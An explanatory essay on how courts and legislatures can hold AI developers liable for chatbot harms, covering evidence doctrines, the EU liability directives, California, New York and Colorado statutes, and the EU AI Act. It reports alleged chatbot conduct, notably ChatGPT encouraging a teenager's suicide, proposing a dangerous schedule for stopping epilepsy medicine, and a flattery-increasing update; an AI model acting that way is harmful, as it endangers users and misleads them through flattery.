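Adam Raine's parents have the transcripts of what ChatGPT wrote to their son. To win a negligence claim, they must also prove what OpenAI failed to do, and the company holds most of the evidence for that, including its test results, earlier complaints and staff messages about the release. Repeating the conversation in front of a jury may not help, because the model could answer differently the second time, and OpenAI may have retired that version. No expert could trace how Adam's messages led to the model's reply.

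Not knowing why an AI system failed is less of an obstacle to proving breach than it seems. When a bus driver brakes too late and hits a pedestrian, the court looks at his training, working hours and driving record, and doesn't need a neuroscientist to explain the delay. Ramakrishnan likewise argues that courts can judge a developer without opening the "black box", since they already judge people without understanding the brain. The harder task is tracing a bad reply to a careless human decision, which several legal rules make easier.

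### Inferring carelessness from the accident

In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's upper window in Liverpool and hit a man in the street. The man could not say what anyone had done wrong. The court still ruled for him, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, and the dealer was better placed to explain what had happened. Lawyers call this inference res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

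In most American states, a jury may, but need not, infer a breach under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur. An older version of the doctrine requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. A newer one requires instead that accidents of this type ordinarily happen because people in the defendant's position are negligent. Ramakrishnan prefers the newer version for AI because control reveals little about whether a developer was careful. For example, OpenAI controls its servers just as fully when ChatGPT gives a good answer as when it gives a bad one.

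A harmful reply may ordinarily mean that the developer was careless, even though a careful developer's chatbot will sometimes give one too. Suppose the invented chatbot, which has 30,000 conversations about suicide a week, would give one harmful reply a week if its developer were careful and 15 if its developer were careless. If half of all developers are careless and they all have equally many users, 15 of every 16 harmful replies come from careless developers' chatbots. The table shows how this share changes with the assumptions.

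| Harmful replies per week | Chance that the developer was careless, if half of developers are | The same chance, if one in ten developers is |
|---|---|---|
| Careful 1, careless 15 | 94% | 63% |
| Careful 1, careless 2 | 67% | 18% |

The inference of breach from a harmful reply is stronger when ordinary precautions prevent a larger share of such replies. A court can therefore draw the inference without knowing why a particular reply went wrong, but it needs some evidence of how much difference the precautions make. An expert could get that evidence by comparing rival chatbots.

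### The malfunction doctrine in products liability

Many states have a similar rule for products. Under the malfunction doctrine, a jury may infer a defect if the product failed in a way that ordinarily results from a defect and the evidence sufficiently rules out other causes. In *Speller v. Sears, Roebuck* (2003), a woman died in a house fire that her family blamed on a refrigerator's wiring. The manufacturer blamed the stove. New York's highest court let the case go to trial without proof of a specific fault, because the family's experts had given reasons for ruling out the stove.

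A similar problem arose with software in the litigation over Toyota cars that allegedly accelerated by themselves. Ida St. John's experts examined the software of her 2005 Camry but could not identify the exact error behind her crash. In 2013 a federal judge in California, applying Georgia law, still let a design claim go to a jury, because there was evidence that the software could fail in this way and a jury could believe her account of what the car did.

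Chatbot plaintiffs have one advantage over her, because a transcript shows exactly what the machine did. It may also rule out the most likely alternative cause, that the user tricked the model into misbehaving. But the doctrine helps only if the court treats the chatbot as a product, and it relies on people being able to recognise a malfunction. A refrigerator that catches fire has clearly malfunctioned, but when a chatbot is supposed to discuss almost anything, it is often unclear whether a bad answer is a malfunction or an ordinary mistake.

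### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule for negligence

Ramakrishnan would bring the doctrine into negligence law, so that it would apply whether or not AI is a product. He suggests two ways to define a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together:

- the model acts much as a person might, and a person who did the same thing would commit a serious and injurious crime or intentional wrong;
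- the model violates a clear and concrete expectation of safety held by its user or by other people.

A plaintiff who proved a malfunction would get to a jury without expert evidence or any other proof of breach. Ramakrishnan reasons that when a model behaves this badly, its developer probably either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew about the danger and released the model anyway. The developer could still show that it had been careful. Under a stronger version of the rule, it would lose unless it proved that it had been.

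Encouraging a user to kill himself is a clear case. In California, a person who deliberately encourages someone's suicide commits a felony, and hardly anyone expects a homework helper to encourage suicide. If the transcripts show what Adam Raine's parents allege, the chatbot's conduct would meet both definitions. OpenAI could then present its testing and the hundred referrals to crisis services, and under the milder version of the rule the jury could still find that it had taken reasonable care.

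The timetable for stopping the epilepsy medicine is a more doubtful case. Practising medicine without a licence is a crime, but if that were enough to trigger the rule, almost any personal medical advice from a chatbot would count as a malfunction, so the rule makes sense only for graver wrongs. Users know that chatbots make mistakes, but most would expect one not to propose a schedule that any pharmacist would recognise as dangerous. If ChatGPT told the woman to stop her tablets all at once, a judge might reasonably apply the rule. If it proposed a cautious reduction that turned out to be too fast for her, her parents should have to prove a breach in the usual way.

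Some scholars value negligence suits because plaintiffs have to uncover facts about how a company behaved, which can damage its reputation and alert regulators. If plaintiffs could reach a jury more easily, they might investigate less. Ramakrishnan replies that it would be unfair to make an injured person with a strong case pay for an investigation that mainly benefits everyone else. Plaintiffs would also still have a reason to investigate, because juries award more against a company that behaved badly. The Raines, for instance, allege that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch to May 13, 2024 to beat Google by a day, and that it squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week.

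### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

Claimants in American courts can demand documents and question witnesses before trial, a process called discovery. Many European countries offer much less. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, narrows that gap for injuries caused by defective products. It covers products released on or after December 9, 2026, a day earlier than it did before a correction published in May 2026.

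Once a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. They can also require a company to present technical evidence in a form that people can understand, since a developer could otherwise hand over millions of lines of logs that the claimant can't interpret. The duty to disclose also applies to claimants, so a developer that shows it needs a user's chat history for its defence can ask for it.

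The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the defendant does not disclose evidence that it had to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

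A further presumption seems designed for opaque systems. Even after disclosure, a claimant may face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. The court must then presume whichever is too difficult to prove, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. The introductory recitals, which the Council of the European Union published with the agreed text, include machine learning as an example of such complexity. A claimant in an AI case does not have to explain the system's characteristics, or how they make causation harder to prove, before the court can accept that the difficulty is excessive.

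The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, dispute that the difficulty of proof is excessive, or use the development-risk defence. The directive sets no threshold for how likely a defect must be, so national courts may set different ones. Rimkutė (2025), in *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, argues that the presumptions nevertheless make an already strict regime even stricter.

A parent in Paris could use these rules to obtain a developer's test results. But if the developer never ran a test, it has no results to disclose, and the presumption for withholding evidence will not apply. The recitals close part of this gap. If EU or national law requires a product to be able to record its operation and the product cannot, the court should presume that it is defective.

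### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission had proposed a second directive in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to produce evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a breach of duty if a company refused. If a claimant proved fault that had probably influenced an AI system's output, the court would have presumed that the fault caused the output.

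In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The American vice president, JD Vance, had recently criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal was already in trouble. Poland, which then held the rotating presidency of the EU Council, had wanted to keep working on it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission published the formal withdrawal on October 6, 2025.

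The withdrawal matters most when the claimant blames someone other than the manufacturer, such as a hospital that used an AI system carelessly, or when the loss is purely financial. National law governs those claims, and the rules on evidence vary between countries.

### A missed brain scan in America and Europe

*Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (Duffourc and Gerke, 2024) shows how an injured patient might recover no damages. In its hypothetical example, an AI system reads head CT scans by itself. It sends patients with suspicious scans to a specialist, but nobody checks the scans it labels normal. It wrongly clears one patient, who suffers because nobody treats the illness.

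In the United States, the patient could sue the manufacturer but would struggle to show that a safer design existed, since the features that make the system unpredictable may also make it accurate. A system that did what its designers intended probably has no manufacturing defect, but there might be one if the manufacturer had planned to train it on scans from varied patients and instead used a narrow group. Approval under the FDA's strictest procedure would probably block the claim, but most medical AI has gone through a less demanding procedure that does not block such claims.

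The patient could also sue the hospital, but the hospital may have chosen, installed and supervised the AI system sensibly, and the system cannot be negligent because it is not a legal person. All but four states allow res ipsa loquitur in malpractice cases, but it fits this case badly. Competent radiologists also miss things, so the mistake does not by itself suggest negligence. The doctrine also usually assumes that the hospital can explain the accident better than the patient can, but a hospital that bought a black box may know almost as little as the patient.

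The new EU rules would give the patient access to the manufacturer's records and perhaps a presumption of defect, but they would not guarantee compensation. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and one missed scan may not prove a defect if the system misses fewer than radiologists do. Duffourc and Gerke foresaw this gap when the directive was still a proposal. They also doubted that the AI Liability Directive would have filled it, because the patient would usually still have had to prove that somebody was at fault.

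### What an expert must show

When a case does need an expert, an American judge decides whether the jury may hear the expert's testimony. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), two families blamed a morning sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told federal judges to examine an expert's method, including whether anyone had tested it, how often it was wrong, and whether other scientists had reviewed it and generally accepted it. The families eventually lost because their experts could not meet this standard. More than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, had found no link between the drug and birth defects.

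Federal Rule of Evidence 702, as amended in 2023, requires the party calling an expert to show that the expert's opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. The Raine case is in California state court, which follows its own rules. Judges there must exclude speculative opinions, and a new scientific technique must be generally accepted by the relevant scientists.

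An expert who claimed to have found the model's "intention" among its billions of internal numbers might well fail these tests. She would do better to count dangerous replies with and without a safeguard. Suppose she replays the epilepsy conversation 200 times on the same version of ChatGPT and gets 20 dangerous timetables, then repeats the test with a check on anti-seizure drugs and gets only one. The jury then has a failure rate and evidence that a precaution works, and OpenAI's expert can repeat the method. If all 200 replies without the check were safe, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1.5 per cent, which is still compatible with the bad reply in the transcript.

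The expert needs access to the version the woman used, with the same instructions, filters and stored memories. A judge should therefore order the developer early in the case to preserve all of these. If the developer has already deleted them, the expert can test a later version, but OpenAI's rapid updates show how misleading that can be.

Courts can accept expert opinion about causation even when there is little research to draw on. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital gave a woman twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Nobody had studied such high doses because hardly anyone had taken them. The court accepted testimony from experts who relied on the timing of the illness, ruled out other causes and compared the case with lung damage from other drugs. It also held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of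 a certain kind of harm, and that harm follows, a jury may find that the negligence caused it.

Ramakrishnan uses the case to answer Weil, who fears that opacity will keep plaintiffs from proving that better testing would have prevented the harm. The answer is persuasive when carelessness greatly increases the rate of harm. If carelessness raises the hypothetical chatbot's harmful replies from one a week to 15, it accounts for 14 of every 15. If it raises them from one to two, it accounts for only half, and the plaintiff should need more evidence.

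Claims that a chatbot caused psychosis will be harder to support than claims about a dangerous dose. Doctors know what happens when a patient stops an anti-seizure drug too quickly, but researchers have barely begun to measure whether long conversations cause delusions or whether people already becoming delusional tend to talk to chatbots for longer. Without better studies, some of these claims may fail as the birth defect claims did.

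Finding an expert may also be difficult, because many of the people who understand the most powerful models work for the developers, used to work for them, or depend on them for access. Ramakrishnan mentions that several staff at METR, a leading independent evaluator, came from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. He suspects that many such experts still own shares in their former employers. A judge can appoint a neutral expert, which would help, but that expert would come from the same small group.

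### What the developer's records can prove

Conversation logs show what the model wrote, which version wrote it and whether any safety filter was triggered. They can support a claim or defeat it, for instance by showing that the user ignored repeated warnings or pretended to be writing a novel. Test records show what the developer looked for, what it found and what it never examined. If OpenAI had measured how often ChatGPT gave dangerous advice about medicines, it could not say that the danger was unknown.

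Internal warnings can prove that managers knew of a danger and had an alternative, and an employee's message about her own work is generally admissible against her employer. Such a warning is weaker evidence that the employee was right, since someone at a large company will object to almost any release. A jury should ask how specific the warning was, what evidence supported it and whether anyone with authority answered it. "This feels slightly off" proves much less than "it failed 40 of 200 tests with teenage users, and we have not fixed it".

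Good records also help a careful company. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI says that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for users' mental health, and that the model passed. The dated test plans and results should show whether that account or the family's account of a rushed week of testing is closer to the truth.

If a company destroys such records, an American federal judge may tell jurors to presume that the lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the company, but only if it meant to deprive its opponent of that evidence. Under the EU directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, even without proof of such intent.

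### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan warns that developers have a reason not to investigate their models, because plaintiffs can use test results and internal memos about risks as evidence that a model caused harm and that the company knew of the danger. Evidence of that knowledge can lead to punitive damages. Makers of other dangerous products have the same incentive, but regulators often require them to test and report. AI developers face less pressure to do so, and the public depends on them to discover risks that few outsiders can study.

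Some invented figures show why a developer might be tempted not to look for dangers. Suppose compensation for a death is $10 million. Families win 40 per cent of their cases against a developer that never looked for the danger, so each death costs it $4 million on average. A second developer investigates, records the danger and prevents half of the deaths. Because of its records, families win 60 per cent of the remaining cases, and in half of those wins the jury adds $30 million in punitive damages. Each remaining death therefore costs it $15 million on average. Even though it prevented half of the deaths, the second developer pays $7.5 million for every $4 million the first one pays.

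Strict liability would not solve this problem. Evidence of bad conduct would still increase the damages, and evidence that a model causes harm would become even more costly to its developer. Because victims must prove causation, a developer can also benefit from releasing a model in a riskier way. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can log what users do with it. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, victims of a cyberattack may never be able to prove which model the attacker used.

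The law already limits the advantage of ignorance, because under *Borel* failing to test can itself be a breach. In the example, ignorance would stop saving money if families won more than 75 per cent of their cases against the developer that never looked. Alternatively, a legislature could exempt developers from punitive damages if they investigated a danger and responded to it in good faith. The second developer's cost would then fall from $7.5 million to $3 million, which is less than the first developer's. A developer that found a grave danger and did nothing should not get the exemption.

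### Protecting repairs, reports and outside reviews

In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars plaintiffs from using a safety measure taken after an accident to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company might delay a repair for fear of appearing to admit fault. Plaintiffs can still use the measure for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies that it was.

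The rule against using later repairs to prove negligence suits a constantly updated chatbot less well than a staircase. It covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's own injury. If OpenAI repairs a fault in March, a user injured in February cannot use the repair to prove negligence, but someone injured in June by a version that lacks the repair can. Most federal courts also hold that the rule does not cover a company's investigation of the accident. A court would therefore exclude evidence of a new filter but might admit the memo explaining why the company needed it. If the aim is to encourage companies to find out what happened, it would make more sense to protect the memo than the filter.

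California's rule against using later repairs as evidence is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that the rule did not apply to strict products liability, so a plaintiff could show the jury that the manufacturer had switched to a stronger metal for a gearbox after his accident. The court reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to risk many more injuries just to keep evidence of a repair out of one trial. If the San Francisco court decides that ChatGPT is a product, the families may be able to use OpenAI's later safeguards to support their strict liability claims, but not to prove negligence.

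Requiring companies to keep records would reduce ignorance directly. A company cannot gain by leaving a test unrecorded if the law requires the record and courts presume that a missing one would have hurt the company's case. The duty should cover specifics such as the model version, the tests and their failure rates, serious complaints, and the reasons for release. A vague duty to document risks would produce a lot of legal boilerplate. Conversation records also need time limits and access restrictions because they contain users' secrets.

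Protected reporting addresses the fear that a written analysis of a mistake will be used in court. Under a 2005 federal law, American hospitals can send analyses of their mistakes to approved safety organisations, and patients generally cannot use those analyses in court, though they can still get their own medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's candid analysis of an incident if the developer promptly sent it to a safety body. The rule should not protect the conversation, the test results or the date managers learned of the danger. Otherwise, a company could hide that evidence by attaching it to a report.

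To encourage developers to hire outside investigators, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that injured someone and had not employed competent, independent people to look for that kind of danger. After a catastrophe, the directors and officers of such a company could be personally liable, which might deter them even if the company was too poor to pay. He suggests similar penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a specific precaution that a comparable rival used.

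These penalties would apply only after a successful lawsuit, so they would do little to deter a developer that expected nobody to trace the harm to it. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that any change to liability can fully remove the incentive to stay ignorant. He wants the law to require developers to investigate, and to give officials or independent experts the power to check, before anyone is hurt, that they are doing so. An evaluator that depends on the developer for access and future work has an incentive to be lenient. An AI regulator could avoid this by hiring the evaluators itself, as Singapore's transport authority did with monitoring firms after the Nicoll Highway collapse.

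## Writing the standard into statutes and regulations

A law that makes developers investigate before anyone is hurt has to work for models that nobody has built yet. It can repeat the courts' general standard of reasonable care, make developers keep their own published promises, or prescribe specific monitoring. It can also approve future changes in advance, or protect developers that pass an outside review. Legislators had tried or proposed all of these by December 2026, and some of the attempts had failed.

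### An open duty of reasonable care

California nearly enacted an open-ended duty of care in 2024. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers of the most expensive models to "take reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering how people used them. He then convened a working group. SB 53, the bill that followed the group's report, is "much narrower" and "very light-touch", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

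Colorado did enact an open duty. *Colorado 2024 SB205 Enrolled* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) required developers of AI used for important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to protect those people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of discrimination. If the state's attorney general sued, a developer that had followed the Act's documentation rules would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut that presumption.

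That duty never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026 and then repealed it. *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, counts the duty among the "vague standards" that the legislature removed. The governor signed the replacement statute on May 14, 2026. It will apply from January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

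The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is mostly about information. Developers must tell deployers about known risks and significant updates, and must keep version numbers and change logs for at least three years. A person who is refused a job or a loan can ask for a human to reconsider. The law does not cover a general chatbot whose maker neither markets it for such decisions nor allows people to use it for them. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. But people keep any right to sue that they had before, and complying with the new law is not a defense. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) therefore predicts that businesses will keep using governance standards to show reasonable care, even though the statute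 no longer requires it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026), by the policy analyst Allie Maloney, calls on Congress to give chatbot companies an open duty to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. The companies would also have to test their products for child safety and publish the results. Maloney points out that 86 per cent of children aged 9 to 17 use AI, but no federal law specifically requires such tests and companies can drop their voluntary promises.

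An open duty adapts to new knowledge better than any other form. If researchers discover next year that a certain kind of memory feature harms teenagers, developers will have to respond without waiting for an amendment. Since negligence law already requires reasonable care, a statute mainly adds a public official who can act before anyone is injured. It can also settle doubts about whether a duty exists. The weakness of an open duty is that developers cannot tell in advance how much testing will be enough. Maloney's version is better than SB205 here because it names the published child-safety tests as a minimum.

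Enforcing a duty through lawsuits also works only if the company has money to pay damages. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Maloney reports that Disney has opened the bidding for a licence to the company's technology at $20 million. The technology may therefore outlast the company against which injured people could bring claims.

### A duty to publish a safety framework and follow it

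California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves much of the standard of care to the developer. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, and must review the framework every year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, and the security of the model's weights.

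Under *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (Counsel Stack, 2025), a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company the duty covers. The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

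New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the act closer to California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. One large difference from California's law, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, is that New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

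The final version of New York's RAISE Act drops an earlier requirement for third-party audits and lowers the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Injured people cannot sue under it, but New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The attorney general announced an enforcement team in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

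A developer that writes its own framework can adopt a better test the day it learns of one, but it can weaken the framework just as quickly. Under SB 53, it must publish a significant change and its reasons within 30 days, so it could relax a limit just before a launch and wait almost a month to explain why. Promising more also exposes a developer to more legal risk, which gives every company a reason to make weaker commitments, such as "we assess" instead of "we stop".

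Both laws also focus on disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. None of the deaths behind the San Francisco suits comes near that threshold. A developer might not have to report even an event like the break-in at Hugging Face if nobody was hurt, the damage stayed below $1 billion, and the model did not deceive the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

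### Prescribed monitoring and incident reports

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further in regulating what companies do after release. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or sorts emergency calls, to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider must write a monitoring plan before selling the system. A provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

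Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities. This restriction could protect evidence that plaintiffs lose when a developer replaces a model. It would be a bad rule if notification delayed repairs by a week, but a provider can comply by sending a short message and then repairing the system immediately.

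These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, largely because the technical standards for companies to follow were not ready. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay in May 2026. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

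A general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, but the Act has separate rules for powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to assess and reduce those risks. They must also report serious incidents, which include a single death, and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

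Mandatory monitoring gives regulators information that a company's own framework might never produce, and reports from many companies can reveal a danger that each of them has seen only once. But Article 72 lets the provider choose what to measure and does not require it to decide what reading would make it act. A company could collect data diligently and file every report on time for years without making that decision.

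Juraku and Sugawara, cited by Kierans and colleagues, found that the Japanese nuclear industry's governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so that serious problems persisted despite formal compliance. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) similarly warns that American state bills will produce "accountability theatre" and favour large companies that can afford compliance departments. It also questions whether there are enough qualified auditors to check the paperwork.

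### Approving future changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again if it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety. That is sensible for a pacemaker but slow for AI software that its maker could improve every few months. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, along with the device. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

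Take an invented company whose program looks for bleeding in head scans and moves urgent cases to the top of a radiologist's list. It would proceed like this:

1. It describes the change it wants to be able to make, which is to retrain the program on images from newer scanners so that it misses fewer bleeds.
2. It writes a protocol. The retrained program must face 500 scans that show bleeding and that it has never seen. It may miss no more than 16 of them, and it may not raise more false alarms than the old version. The company will check the results separately for each type of scanner and each main group of patients. The protocol also covers how it will tell hospitals about the update and watch for problems.
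3. It assesses the change's benefits and risks. For example, a program that learns the newer scanners might get worse at reading images from older ones.
4. The FDA reviews the plan with the device and authorises both.
5. A year later, the company retrains the program and runs the tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. If it fails, the company may not release it.

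If the company later wanted the program to find tumours as well, it would have to apply again, because the plan covers only bleeding.

This is the strictest of the existing forms because the company must set the pass mark before it sees the results. The company can still cheat, or fool itself, by repeating the test. A version that misses 5 per cent of bleeds in the long run has about a 3 per cent chance of missing 16 or fewer in 500. If the company tests 20 such versions, each on fresh scans, there is about an even chance that at least one passes by luck. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts.

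Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that continues to learn after release does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment.

The method works less well for a chatbot, which the FDA does not ordinarily regulate and which has no single task to grade. A plan can set a pass mark only for a danger that somebody has thought of, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery when it updated ChatGPT in April 2025. If it had promised earlier that year that no update would make ChatGPT more flattering by a stated measure, the April update would probably have broken that promise. A pass mark can also stay in force after the science behind it is out of date. If the FDA had approved a chatbot based on its replies to single questions about suicide, the company would have had permission to keep improving those replies while long conversations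 went wrong.

### Safe harbours for developers that pass a review

A safe harbour rewards compliance instead of penalising non-compliance. Ohio has had one for data security since 2018. A business that suffers a data breach has a defence against negligence claims if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. When the framework changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version, so the legal standard can reflect new knowledge without an amendment to the statute.

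SB 813, a California AI bill introduced in 2025, would have shielded developers that met standards set by third parties, even if no law contained those standards. Kierans and colleagues propose a similar federal scheme, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident to the insurance available to it. A federal body would certify AI developers' safety practices, and a limit on liability would encourage developers to take part. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that capping liability does not limit the damage an accident can do.

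Michigan's experience with medicines shows the danger of a complete shield from lawsuits. Under a law passed in the 1990s, people there generally could not sue a drug company over an FDA-approved medicine unless the company had deceived or bribed the agency. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003). The next year Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks, and Michigan patients had little hope of compensation. The legislature repealed the shield in 2023.

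The FDA knows far more about testing drugs than anyone knows about testing chatbots, so a complete liability shield for AI would rest on weaker evidence than Michigan's shield for FDA-approved drugs did. It would also remove a developer's reason to keep looking for problems after passing review, and give developers more reason to choose a lenient reviewer. A weaker reward, such as the exemption from punitive damages for developers that investigate in good faith, avoids most of these problems because developers must still compensate victims.

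### The proposals from Anthropic and Dario Amodei

Developers are now drafting rules for themselves. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that provision because the wording was not precise enough.

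The most serious defect is that the government must show that disaster is imminent before it can block a model. Under deep uncertainty, it may have good reason to fear a model without being able to show this, and the developer will have the best evidence. It would be better to let the government block a release until the developer shows that it has carried out specified tests. Unlicensed evaluators add to the problem because a developer could hire an undemanding one.

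Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further the next month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His plan for the leading companies includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to stop dangerous training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Like the first clozapine limits, those numbers are not based on any theory, but a fixed wait is easy to enforce and gives evaluators time to find problems. The wait will achieve little unless the law also specifies what evaluators must test and what result would extend it.

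David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since a company that helps write a rule can choose requirements it already meets and its rivals do not. But a rule that binds only the leading companies burdens Amodei's own company first. Legislators can reduce the risk further by having people with no stake in any developer set the tests and paying them from a general levy.

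### One death under each kind of law

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer learns that its general-purpose chatbot wrote a timetable for stopping an anti-seizure drug, and that a user died after following it. The developer's obligations would depend heavily on the form of the law.

| Form of law | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Open duty of care | Whatever a reasonable developer would do, which a court or regulator would decide later |
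| Framework laws in California and New York | Probably nothing, unless its own framework promised more, because one such death is not a catastrophe |
| EU AI Act, if the model poses systemic risk | Track and document the death, and report it and possible corrective measures without undue delay |
| Approval of changes in advance, if the FDA's system covered chatbots | Release a repair that the plan allowed and that passed its tests, or apply for approval of a different one |
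| Safe harbour, if Ohio's rule covered AI | Keep following the recognised framework, which might protect it from the family's claim |

### How written rules return to court

Violating a safety statute can be enough to prove a breach of the duty of care. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by law was negligence in itself. But the statute must be meant to protect people like the victim from the type of harm that occurred. SB 53 is about catastrophes, so the parents of the woman with epilepsy could not use a violation of it to prove breach.

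The violation must also be relevant to the alleged carelessness. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a man without a medical licence injured a patient, and the same court held that the missing licence did not prove he had treated her carelessly. A developer that misses New York's registration deadline on January 1 has broken the law, but missing the deadline doesn't show how it tested its model. Courts also excuse some violations. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), two people had walked on the wrong side of a road because traffic on the correct side was much heavier. The court did not treat this as negligence, since obeying the rule would have put them in more danger.

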